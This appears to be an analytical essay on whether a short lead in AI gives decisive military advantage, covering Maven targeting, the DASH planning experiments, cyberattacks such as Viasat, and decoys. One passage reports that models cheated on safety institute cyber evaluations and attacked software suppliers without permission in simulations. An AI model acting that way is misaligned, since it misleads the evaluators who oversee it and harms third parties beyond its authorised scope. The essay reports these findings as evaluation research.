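AI's part in the strike remains disputed. American officials told *The New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, while O'Connor says that ignored warnings and overreliance on AI are also blamed in media reports. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. If the preliminary account is right, the failure came at Boyd's first step, observation, because the information was about ten years old, and a shorter decision cycle would only have made the strike happen sooner. Military Times reported that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one in February.

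Pentagon data published in 2024 suggest that Maven needs this kind of checking. It identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. These figures measure the recognition of objects in images, not the accuracy of strikes, and CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since then. A different experimental program, which the Air Force described in 2021, was right only about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence, so an officer who relied on that rating would have checked its results far too little.

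Independent findings about Maven's effect on civilians come from an earlier campaign in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi's investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced AI to its targeting there, and found no evidence that AI reduced it. The rise may have had other causes, but the finding is a reason not to assume that faster targeting is also more careful.

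### What the strikes achieved

By August, the United States had severely damaged Iran's conventional forces. It had quickly gained control of the air, and American officials said that Iran's navy and air force no longer existed. But Price (2026) reports in *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war* that President Trump had expected the war to last four or five weeks, and after six months it had no end in sight. Iran had largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about 20% of the world's oil, and it still had a stockpile of enriched uranium, probably buried under bombed sites. In late November, O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that tried to pass through the strait.

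Mobile launchers come closest in this war to testing the time-sensitive target model. KQ2, an American broadcaster, cited intelligence sources who said that Iran had some success in firing from its launchers and then moving them, which made them hard to track. Iran also had tunnels to hide them in, and a fast targeting cycle doesn't help until someone has found the launcher.

Even the surviving launchers were hard to count. In early April, American assessments put about 50% of them intact, while the Israeli military thought only 20% to 25% still worked. Israel Hayom (2026) explains that Israel counted launchers trapped in bombed tunnels as lost and the United States did not. A month later, an American official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Iran still had about 75% of its mobile launchers and 70% of its missiles. The official also said Iran had reopened almost all of its underground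 stores, which suggests that the American counting method was safer. The day before that report, Trump had put the surviving missiles at 18% or 19%.

Damage assessment matters for the speed of decisions because each new round of Boyd's cycle starts by observing what the last action achieved. Klare writes that Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. If a report wrongly lists a launcher as destroyed, the new list will leave it out, and producing the list faster doesn't help.

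In July, after two weeks of renewed strikes around the strait, Cooper advised stopping them. According to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), he said the strikes had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, but the designated targets there were mostly exhausted. Forces had also never struck 20% of the targets designated for the original campaign. So planners had run short of useful targets around the strait while thousands probably remained elsewhere, and slow planning was not the obvious obstacle in either case.

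The supply of weapons was a more serious constraint. Ynet's *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets* reports that American forces had fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks and about 1,100 air-launched cruise missiles, which could take nearly four years to replace.

Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The war supports his view, but nobody knows how the campaign would have gone without Maven, so its contribution is unclear. Better targeting may have saved American lives or shortened the first phase. But even with a large edge in targeting and overwhelming air superiority, the United States did not gain a decisive military advantage over Iran within nine months. Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that Maven is nothing like superintelligence, but a faster planner would still have faced the same hidden launchers, and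 missiles take time to build.

### Machine-made plans in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force's DASH experiments of 2025 provide better evidence about planning speed, because people and software worked on similar problems. After the first experiment, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes.

In DASH-2, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. The developers first watched crews work without help. The Air Force then compared crews working alone with crews using the tools, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). DASH-3 covered broader "courses of action", such as how to protect a drifting warship or move aircraft from a damaged base. American, Canadian and British personnel took part.

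| Experiment | People working alone | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, speed | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, speed | About 19 minutes | Up to 90% faster |
| DASH-3, share of plans that were viable | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The DASH-2 figures imply that the software produced 400 times as many plans per minute as people did. However, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that a general on the program said not all of the machine's plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. This is hard to reconcile with the official statement that the software was as accurate as people. According to the same statement, one tool's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time, though a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%.

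Checking takes up much of the time saved. If an officer needs a minute to check each of ten plans, the process takes just over ten minutes instead of 16. Against the launcher that stays for ten minutes on average, the chance of success rises from 20% to 36%. If 70% of the plans are valid and he stops at the first valid one, he needs about a minute and a half on average, and the chance rises to about 85%. That improvement depends on him being able to recognise a subtle error in one minute.

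The apparently stronger DASH-3 result compares the best tool with typical human performance. The Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), gives the 97% figure for that tool alone. The tool's developers had reformatted all the briefing data so the software could read it. The people had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and then work under deliberate pressure on problems outside their usual training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) also reports that the experiment used unclassified approximations of real data and that none of the companies' tools was ready for operations.

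Producing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan it can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, making this one 90% shorter would cut the total by about 7%. Other software could speed up the remaining steps, but DASH-3 didn't test this. The experiments are good evidence that software can draft plans very quickly from clean data, but they provide much less evidence about how those plans would fare against an enemy who reacts.

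### Traps beyond the enemy's planning horizon

Pruet and colleagues' trap argument is about how far ahead a side plans, not how fast. They define a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions over which a system can reliably judge the consequences, given realistic limits on time, computing power and information. Trap depth is the number of decisions a planner must look ahead to see that an attractive move is harmful.

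A change to supply lines is one example of a decision whose danger may appear only several steps later. Suppose an army captures a lightly guarded rail junction that offers a shorter supply route. It sends its fuel through the junction, closes its old depots, and advances further than the old route allowed. The enemy, which left the junction lightly guarded on purpose, then destroys a bridge behind the leading units, and they run out of fuel. An army that thinks only three decisions ahead would see a better route and miss the danger, because the enemy's attack on the bridge is the fourth decision.

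Going from two decisions to three doesn't help the army in this example, but going from three to four saves it. Pruet and colleagues add that setting traps becomes rational when success brings a large gain and failure only a moderate loss.

They don't show how deep real traps are or how far ahead military staffs and AI systems can see. Chess programs beat people partly by looking further ahead, but in chess both players can see the whole board and the rules never change.

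War is less predictable. If a planner can predict each step in a sequence with 80% reliability, a four-step trap works as planned about 41% of the time and a seven-step trap about 21%. At 21%, the trap is worth setting only if the gain from success is nearly four times the loss from failure. Foresight can also take a lot of computation. With ten options at each decision, looking one decision further means considering ten times as many sequences, unless the software can safely ignore most of them. The army at the junction could protect itself without foreseeing anything by keeping one of its old depots open.

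### Old information and fast thinking

In a 2026 RAND report, Burdette and colleagues conclude that a lack of information limits commanders more than a lack of thinking capacity does. Similarly, CSIS reports an estimate by Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, that before software like Maven, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If he is right, instant analysis would have made the work only about 3% faster, while gathering data ten times as fast would have made it almost eight times as fast.

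Much of that gain doesn't require a leading AI model. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes how the US National Security Agency began in 2007 to combine and process intelligence inside Iraq instead of sending it elsewhere. This cut the time intelligence took to reach troops from days or weeks to hours or even minutes. It argues that a military doesn't need the most advanced model, only one good enough to work with its data and weapons. It lists poor data, models that never leave the laboratory and too little training for users among the common reasons for failure.

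The same result holds in the launcher model, because the age of the information matters as much as the time spent planning. Suppose one side has a better planner that needs only one minute but works from images 15 minutes old. The other side's planner needs five minutes but works from images two minutes old. If both sides' weapons arrive almost instantly, the first side finds the launcher still in place 20% of the time and the second side 50% of the time.

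AI can improve the information too. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS credits image recognition with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. If these figures are roughly right, a lead in AI could matter a good deal for a side that also has the satellites and drones to supply the images. But Grossman and Goldman point out that an enemy can attack every step in building and using a model, including its data. Faster planning is of little use to a commander whose images are false or missing.

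## Cyberattacks at the start of a war

An enemy can also cut off a commander's information by attacking the computers and radio links that carry it. Of the weapons states already use, cyberattacks come closest to supporting Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because a program that can break into one machine can often break into thousands of identical ones the same night.

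### Why striking first might pay

Attackers usually enter a network long before they do any damage, for example through a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. They then learn how the network works. Nothing visible happens until they strike, so the victim may get no warning.

But attackers can lose this access. Once defenders see an attack, they can study it, fix the flaw and warn others who use the same software. An attacker who uses a flaw against one radar station may be unable to use it against fifty others later, so he has a reason to hit them all at once. He can also lose access by accident, when the owner replaces a server or installs a routine update. If each foothold has a 5% chance of disappearing in any month, an attacker with 40 footholds would have about 22 left after a year and 12 after two. A government that expects a war therefore has a reason to use its footholds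 at the start, or even to start the war sooner. That temptation would be most dangerous if the footholds were in an enemy's nuclear command system.

The same secrecy makes cyberattacks hard to test. An army can test a new missile in public without making the design less effective, but attackers can't rehearse on the real network without risking discovery. They can practice on a replica, but it may be inaccurate or out of date.

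Threats are difficult to make credibly for a similar reason, as the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013). If a government reveals how it would shut down a rival's radars, the rival fixes them, but the rival may not believe a threat that comes without details. A secret edge may therefore help to win a war without helping to prevent one, because the rival can't consider it when deciding whether to fight.

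### The attack on Viasat

About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian military intelligence launched a cyberattack on KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's army and police were among its customers, according to government contracts described in Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022).

The attackers disabled modems on the ground and left the satellite alone. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) says that they knocked out most of the modems then active in Ukraine, which belonged to several thousand customers, as well as tens of thousands of modems elsewhere in Europe. Many of the modems dropped off the network within about 45 minutes. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* puts the total number of modems knocked out at 40,000 to 45,000. About 5,800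 wind turbines in Germany kept turning but lost their remote connection.

Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours and fully within several days, but many customers waited much longer to get back online. Some modems recovered after an over-the-air update, while others were still offline more than two weeks later. By 30 March, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements, enough for roughly two thirds to three quarters of the modems it had lost.

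The attack's effect on Ukraine's army is much less clear. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, said in March 2022 that it had caused "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". Many journalists took him to mean military communications, and MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2022) reported an immediate and significant loss for the Ukrainian military. Zhora later denied this in an interview for Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, saying that the army mainly used landlines, which kept working, and that the satellite service was only a backup.

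His critics replied that landlines don't reach soldiers at the front, and that satellite links would have mattered most there because Russia was also jamming radios. Some Ukrainian commanders had to drive to their troops to give orders. One brigade commander said that military communications were "completely paralyzed", but the report that quoted him attributed this to jamming and didn't mention Viasat. Someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military told Zero Day that the army had too little Viasat equipment for its loss to have a huge impact, and that mobile networks never went down. Terminals for Starlink, another satellite internet service, began to arrive four days after the attack.

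Experts reached opposite conclusions about the Viasat attack. Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, who called it "perhaps the most strategically impactful cyber operation in wartime history", and James Lewis, who thought it gave Russia no military advantage. Bateman finds it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the loss of Viasat made the jamming around Kyiv worse. He also notes that the Ukrainian government has reasons to present the war positively, and that a company like Viasat may want to play down its embarrassment. The effect seems most likely to have been modest and local. Alperovitch's claim could be true even so, because there have been very few disruptive cyberattacks in wartime.

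Russia's other cyberattacks follow the pattern the first-mover argument predicts. Microsoft counted 22 Ukrainian organisations that faced data-destroying attacks in the first week of the war. It detected about three attacks a week over the next five weeks, and only one a week from mid-April. Russia used four new kinds of destructive software in the first week, but Microsoft found no new ones between early April and late June. Bateman thinks Russia could keep up a militarily useful pace of attacks for a few weeks at most, partly because it had used up tools it had prepared in advance.

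Two NATO intelligence officials said that on the first day of its invasion of Ukraine, Russia deployed more destructive software than the rest of the world's cyber powers typically use in a year. But Microsoft found only "limited operational impact" on the victims, and Russia failed to take Kyiv. Russia's better preparation may have done little more than add to the confusion of the first days.

### The raid on Caracas

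A cyberattack that works for only a few hours is more useful in an operation that lasts one night. On 3 January 2026, American forces flew into Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s new ‘non-kinetic effects cell’ bolsters Gen. Caine’s goal* reports that more than 150 aircraft took part. General Dan Caine, the highest-ranking American military officer, said that Cyber Command, Space Command and others had begun "layering different effects" to "create a pathway" for the helicopters. President Trump credited "a certain expertise that we have" with turning off most of the city's lights.

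Unnamed officials then went further, according to *Cyberattack in Venezuela demonstrated precision of U.S. capabilities* (Barnes and Kurmanaev, 2026). They said that a cyberattack had cut power to the capital, that the attackers had been able to let it come back on, and that cyberweapons had also interfered with air defence radar. But Venezuela's most powerful radar was already not working.

Officials have confirmed much less. In June 2026, General Joshua Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, told a Senate committee that his staff had worked to "integrate cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission. Rudd (2026) doesn't say in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* what those effects were or whether they affected the power grid. Two other officials had declined to discuss specific capabilities at a Senate hearing in January, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela,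 Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront’*.

Physical damage is a simpler possible explanation for the blackout. Videos and photographs show bullet holes, destroyed equipment and fires at three or more electrical substations in Caracas. Specialists interviewed for CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* agreed that this damage alone could have caused the outages. A Venezuelan systems engineer with a team in the country said that the affected areas lost power for a couple of hours, which fits physical damage better than a cyberattack. She also denied that the blackout was widespread.

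*Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that a cyberattack wouldn't explain the raid's success even if it caused the blackout, because the raiders mainly needed to disable the air defences and could do that with jammers or bombs. Bombing is also more certain to work than a cyberattack. Venezuela's grid was an easy target in any case, since a single dam supplies about 70% to 80% of the country's electricity and poor maintenance had caused blackouts for years.

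Cyberattacks can still help in a raid. Suppose the raiders need to disable three systems, and bombs disable each one with 90% reliability. Bombing alone then disables all three 73% of the time. A cyberattack that works on each system 80% of the time would, alone, disable all three only 51% of the time. But if the raiders use both methods on every system, and the two methods fail independently, the chance of disabling all three is 94%. The cyberattack isn't decisive in this example, but adding it to the bombing cuts the risk of failure from 27% to 6%.

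A cyberattack also takes a long time to prepare. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, told CyberScoop that planners had probably spent months finding cyber targets and days working out physical ones, for an operation that lasted one night. A country that wants to add cyberattacks to its physical strikes has to choose its target months ahead.

### How far AI has moved the capability

AI might shorten those months. The best public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. Its test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploration to complete control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

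AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The newer version was also the first model to solve a second network, built around industrial equipment, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

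The difference between three and six successes in ten attempts could easily be luck. If it is real, it shows how small gains in reliability compound over a long chain of steps. If all 32 steps are equally hard and one failed step ends the attack, a 30% success rate requires 96.3% reliability at each step and a 60% rate requires 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of complete attacks.

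AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving at hacking. It gives them self-contained tasks and estimates the length of task they can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. If the length doubles every eight months, a model six months ahead can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rival can, and if it doubles every 4.7 months, about 2.4 times as long.

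These estimates are rough. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the set. The test can barely measure the newest models because they solve nearly all of the long tasks. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, which makes the results comparable but understates what the models can do.

Later results are higher. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on the 32-step network, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on 226 challenges that use real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%), according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

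On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the company's 2025 safety framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new attacks on such systems when given only a broad goal. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement of the model's danger, not of its value in a war.

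AISI's simulated networks are much easier targets than a defended military network. The model starts with access to the network, which can take months to get in a real campaign. The networks are small and full of known types of weakness. They have no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

The lack of defenders in the test could matter a great deal. If defenders had a 1% chance of catching and stopping the model at each step, its 60% success rate would fall to about 43%. With a 5% chance at each step it would fall to 12%, and with a 10% chance to 2%. These detection rates are invented, and a careful model might take fewer risks if alarms had consequences. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it is building harder tests with active defences.

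In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so some scores may overstate the models' skill. In September it found that Astra, in simulations, attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A commander who has timed a cyberattack to the minute can't use a program that picks its own targets. Russia's attack on Viasat spilled over into several countries that weren't in the war, and a less predictable weapon could do this on a larger scale.

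### What a lead in finding flaws could buy

The best argument that a short lead matters is that a side whose model finds software flaws before the enemy's model does can stockpile them in secret and use them all on the first day of a war.

Suppose two rivals run different software of similar quality. Each side's model finds 20 serious flaws a month in its own software and 20 in the enemy's. The follower's model finds the same flaws in the same order as the leader's, but later. Each side needs two months to install a fix after finding a flaw in its own software.

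With a three-month lead in finding software flaws, the leader can use each flaw in the follower's software for five months, because the follower takes three months to find it and two more to fix it. If the leader finds 20 such flaws a month, it has 100 usable flaws at any time. The follower has none, because the leader finds each flaw in its own software three months before the follower does and fixes it within two.

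| Lead | Flaws the leader can use | Flaws the follower can use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| 1 month | 60 | 20 |
| 2 months | 80 | 0 |
| 3 months | 100 | 0 |

Once the lead is as long as the patching time, the follower has no usable flaws left. Faster patching lowers this threshold, so if both sides can fix a flaw in a week, a one-week lead is enough. That lead would give the leader only about ten usable flaws, but a three-month lead would still give about 65. This effect supports Aschenbrenner's argument more than any of the historical cases does, because it requires no factories and no gap of decades.

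These assumptions favor the leader. If software contains so many flaws that two models seldom find the same ones, each side's repairs remove few of the flaws the other has found, and the follower can still attack with many of its own. The rivals may also use the same commercial software. The leader must then either leave its own systems exposed or report the flaw to the manufacturer, whose fix also protects the enemy. The lead may be short, too. AISI found that some freely downloadable models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

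Attackers may not be limited by a shortage of unknown flaws. According to The Record, the attackers in the Viasat case didn't use an unknown flaw, and a Viasat executive said better basic security could probably have prevented part of the attack. AI could make lapses in basic security easier to exploit, but it could also help defenders find them, and neither side would need the leading model.

### Redundancy, recovery and repair

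Even 100 usable flaws would not guarantee an army's defeat. The flaws must be in systems that matter on the day, and the victim must have no alternatives. Ukraine had landlines, mobile phones and soon Starlink. In March 2022, a cyberattack and the emergency measures against it cut Ukrtelecom, the country's largest landline operator, to 15% of its normal connectivity, but the company had largely restored service by the next day. In April, Ukrainian and Slovak specialists stopped an attack that, according to Zhora, would have cut off power to as many as two million people.

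Missiles did far more damage in Ukraine than cyberattacks did. According to Bateman, President Zelenskyy said in early November 2022 that recent physical strikes had left 4.5 million Ukrainians without power. A destroyed transformer can take months to replace, while an organisation with good backups can restore deleted data much sooner.

Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* mainly argues that temporary damage from a cyberattack has little lasting value unless an army uses it to take something permanent. If an outage lasts one day and an armoured column covers 40 kilometres a day, the column can advance at most 40 kilometres during the outage. Jon Lindsay reached a similar view in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), which examines the program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet took great resources and detailed intelligence to build, and it slowed Iran's enrichment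 only temporarily.

In *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015), Gartzke and Lindsay add that cyberattacks depend on deception, which defenders can use too. Defenders can plant false files and decoy machines, so an intruder has to move slowly in case of a trap. Both wrote long before AI could attack a network by itself. Cheaper and faster attacks weaken Lindsay's point about cost, and an attacker with a large enough stock of them could strike again each time the victim recovers. Gartzke's point about exploiting the damage still holds, because troops have to move while the enemy's systems are down.

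Separate networks also make an army's equipment harder for hackers to reach. Bateman found no publicly confirmed case of Russian hackers directly disrupting Ukrainian military equipment in the field. Much of that equipment was Soviet-era and presumably had little or no connection to any network. An army that depends on a system like Maven has more to lose from a cyberattack, so the side with better AI might also be the easier target.

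Burdette and colleagues at RAND argue that AI could eventually favour the defence, because developers can use it to find and remove flaws before they deploy their software. Attackers would then have fewer flaws to collect. In the example above, if the defender's developers removed 90% of the flaws that the leader's model could have found, the leader would find two a month instead of 20. With a lead of three months and two months for patching, it would have a stock of ten flaws instead of 100.

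To find flaws in software before an attacker can exploit them, its developer needs a model nearly as good as the attacker's. A developer whose model is three months behind will miss the flaws that only the leading model can find, unless they delay the software's release until they catch up. If friendly companies make the leading model, they can give the developer early access, so a lead in AI can strengthen defence as well as attack.

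Old software is the main difficulty, because militaries keep ships, radars and aircraft for decades, and their engineers may have to test a weapon again after every change to its code. Until they have repaired or replaced those systems, attackers can use AI to search for flaws in code that nobody checked with AI before it went into service. RAND recommends that the US military invest in cyber resilience, the ability to keep fighting while some systems are down. This makes sense for this period because it doesn't require anyone to find every flaw first.

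## Hiding from better sensors: Scud launchers in 1991 and Kosovo in 1999

Precise weapons and fast planning are useless against a target that nobody can find. Over Iraq in 1991 and Kosovo in 1999, the air forces with the best sensors of their day searched for military vehicles whose crews were trying to hide them. Pilots reported many hits, but investigators could later confirm only a small fraction.

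### The Scud hunt

The Scud is a Soviet-designed ballistic missile that Iraq fired from large trucks. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition's commander, called it "militarily insignificant" at the outset. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, commanders did not turn to the mobile launchers until four days into the air campaign, and senior officers later admitted underestimating the missiles' political impact. Iraq fired 40 Scuds at Israel and 46 at Saudi Arabia, according to an account of the war in GulfLINK's archive. One hit an American barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 people.

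Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* counts 2,493 flights against Scud targets, or about 29 for every missile Iraq fired. Coalition aircrews reported hitting about 100 mobile launchers. But according to GulfLINK's *VII. SCUD OXIDIZER INCIDENTS*, the Gulf War Air Power Survey found that most, and possibly all, of these were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like Scuds on the aircraft's sensors.

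According to SOF News' *Desert Storm*, Scud crews survived by camouflaging their launchers, often moving them at night, and driving to another hiding place as soon as they had fired. A launch gave away the launcher's position, but a crew that left within minutes could be gone before an aircraft arrived. Decoy vehicles also drew aircraft elsewhere.

Hiding places also limit what a better sensor can achieve. If a launcher spends 23 hours a day under a bridge, an aircraft that passes at a random time has about a 4% chance of catching it in the open. A sensor that detects half of all exposed launchers would find this one on 2% of passes, and a perfect sensor would find it on 4%. Watching the bridge all day would help far more. American and British commandos reportedly found nine launchers under one bridge on the Baghdad–Amman highway, as well as preparations for a final barrage of up to 29 missiles.

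The hunt may still have reduced the number of launches. Iraq launched about five Scuds a day in the first ten days and only one a day over the remaining 33, about 130 fewer missiles than if it had kept up the original rate. The account in GulfLINK's archive attributes the drop to the intensity of the search. This is plausible because crews who have to stay hidden can't shoot as often, but the planned barrage suggests that Iraq was also saving missiles. The search also took aircraft, including two prototype radar planes built to track large troop movements, away from other work.

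### Counting wrecks in Kosovo

From March to June 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. General Henry Shelton, then the highest-ranking American officer, claimed that the bombing had destroyed large numbers of vehicles. Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report* compares his claim with the much lower figures that *Newsweek* published in May 2000. NATO's revised count from September 1999, which a British minister reported to Parliament (Hansard, 2000), falls between the two.

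| Count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Shelton's claim | About 120 | About 220 |
| NATO's revised count, destroyed or damaged | 93, including self-propelled guns | 153 |
| Wrecks that NATO confirmed on the ground | 14, plus 12 self-propelled guns | 12 |
| *Newsweek*'s figures | 14 | 18 |

*Newsweek* took its figures from what it called a suppressed report. According to Dejevsky (2000), *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*, the report's investigators had logged only 58 accurate strikes out of the 744 that NATO had "confirmed". *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, identifies the document as a working draft of one volume of a longer study. The magazine generally takes the Air Force's side, but NATO had hardly hidden the 14 tank wrecks *Newsweek* reported, since the official count includes them too.

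The dispute is about vehicles that left no wreck. According to The Independent, a team of 35 experts visited 429 locations and investigated 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. They found 26 wrecks and accepted another 67 strikes based on multiple sources, for the total of 93. Of the rest, 19 were duplicates, 60 could not be confirmed and nine were decoys. General John Corley, who led the assessment, said that armies routinely clear the battlefield after a fight and that the Serbs could have taken damaged vehicles away for spare parts.

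A critic replied in a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine that Corley's team had made a case for only 77 kills, and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 repeat hits as separate kills. NATO found wrecks for 28% of the tanks and guns in its count but only 8% of the carriers. This fits Corley's explanation, because carriers are lighter and easier to tow, but pilots mistaking trucks for carriers could also explain it. NATO probably hit between 26 and 93 tanks and guns, and the published evidence doesn't narrow that range much further.

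Decoys explain only part of the shortfall. Nine of the 181 strikes (5%) hit decoys, and even if all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the share would be 38%. A NATO pilot writing for NDU Press (2019) remembers that decoys multiplied as the war went on, and that Serbian forces drove between villages in civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules forbade him to attack.

Hiding kept much of the Yugoslav army intact, but NATO still won. Yugoslavia withdrew its forces from Kosovo in June, after NATO had stepped up its attacks on power stations, bridges and other targets that couldn't be moved or hidden.

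### More sensors, and a new war of decoys

Drones can now watch a bridge for hours, private companies sell detailed satellite photographs, and software can search the images for vehicles. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that a drone can reveal even a single fighting position to enemy commanders with heavy weapons available.

Large formations are even easier to find. In late February 2022, newspapers around the world printed commercial satellite images from the American company Maxar that showed a Russian column about 60 kilometres long on the roads north of Kyiv. Knowing where the column was wasn't enough to destroy it. Later images showed that much of it had dispersed, with some vehicles parked among trees.

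Access to such images still depends on governments. At Washington's request, Maxar (now Vantor) and its competitor Planet Labs stopped publishing detailed images of the war zone during the 2026 war with Iran, according to the translator's introduction to *خسارة حرب المستقبل* (Scharre, 2026), an essay on American military superiority. Large aircraft at well-known bases were still hard to hide, and Iranian missiles destroyed an American radar plane and hit five tanker aircraft at bases in the Gulf.

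Iran hid its weapons more successfully. It used so many dummy launchers that American analysts didn't know how many of the launchers hit were real, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in The Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence*. It also dispersed its launchers across the country, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says*. Scharre counts more than 2,200 Iranian missiles fired in the first 39 days, despite the American air campaign.

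Estimates of what Iran had left already conflicted in the spring and stayed far apart. President Trump said in June that Iran had 22% of its missiles left, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Hits Iran Radar Sites; Trump Says Missile Arsenal Down to 22%* (2026). By mid-November, the American estimate was 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half of the pre-war stock, according to Ben Ari's *הערכת המודיעין שסותרת את ההצהרות על "השמדה"* (2026). Some of these may be new, since an Israeli official warned that Iran was rearming. A large edge in sensors and software didn't make the decoys useless, but it is hard to say how much they contributed, because tunnels and quick repairs also saved many launchers.

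### Using AI to hide

In their 2026 RAND report, Burdette and colleagues expect AI to help militaries both find enemy forces and hide their own. It would help with finding because software can quickly combine information from many sensors. For hiding, their "fog of war machine" is software that plans deception. According to ScienceBlog, it would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. It might even reveal a few real units to confuse the enemy further.

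Edward Geist, one of the RAND authors, had already proposed such machines with Marjory Blumenthal in *Military Deception* (War on the Rocks, 2019). The article describes a method in which one program produces fakes and another tries to tell them from real examples. Each learns from the other's results, so the fakes improve. An army could use this method to imitate the radar or heat signature of a missile launcher. It has plenty of real launchers to copy, while the enemy has to learn from the glimpses it gets, some of which may be deliberately misleading.

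This is still mostly a proposal. Making a convincing radar image on a computer is much easier than building a physical object that looks right to radar, heat sensors and cameras from every angle. But *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops are learning to change how their vehicles appear to sensors and to feed false data to enemy AI. *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Corn, 2026) warns that a false target can get civilians killed if they are where the enemy thinks the launcher is.

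RAND also argues mathematically that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard". Suppose a radar, a heat sensor and a camera each detect the same ten vehicles. A program must work out which radar blip matches which hot spot and which object in the photograph. There are about 3.6 million ways to match two lists of ten, and about 13 trillion ways to match three. Known methods can still find the best match between two lists quickly. For three or more, the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as the lists get longer, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

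NP-hardness describes the worst case. If the ten vehicles are parked in five pairs kilometres apart, the program can confuse a vehicle only with its neighbour. Each pair has four possible matches across the three sensors, so there are 20 possibilities to check instead of 13 trillion. The program also may not need the best answer. Delivery companies plan good routes every day, although finding the shortest one is also NP-hard.

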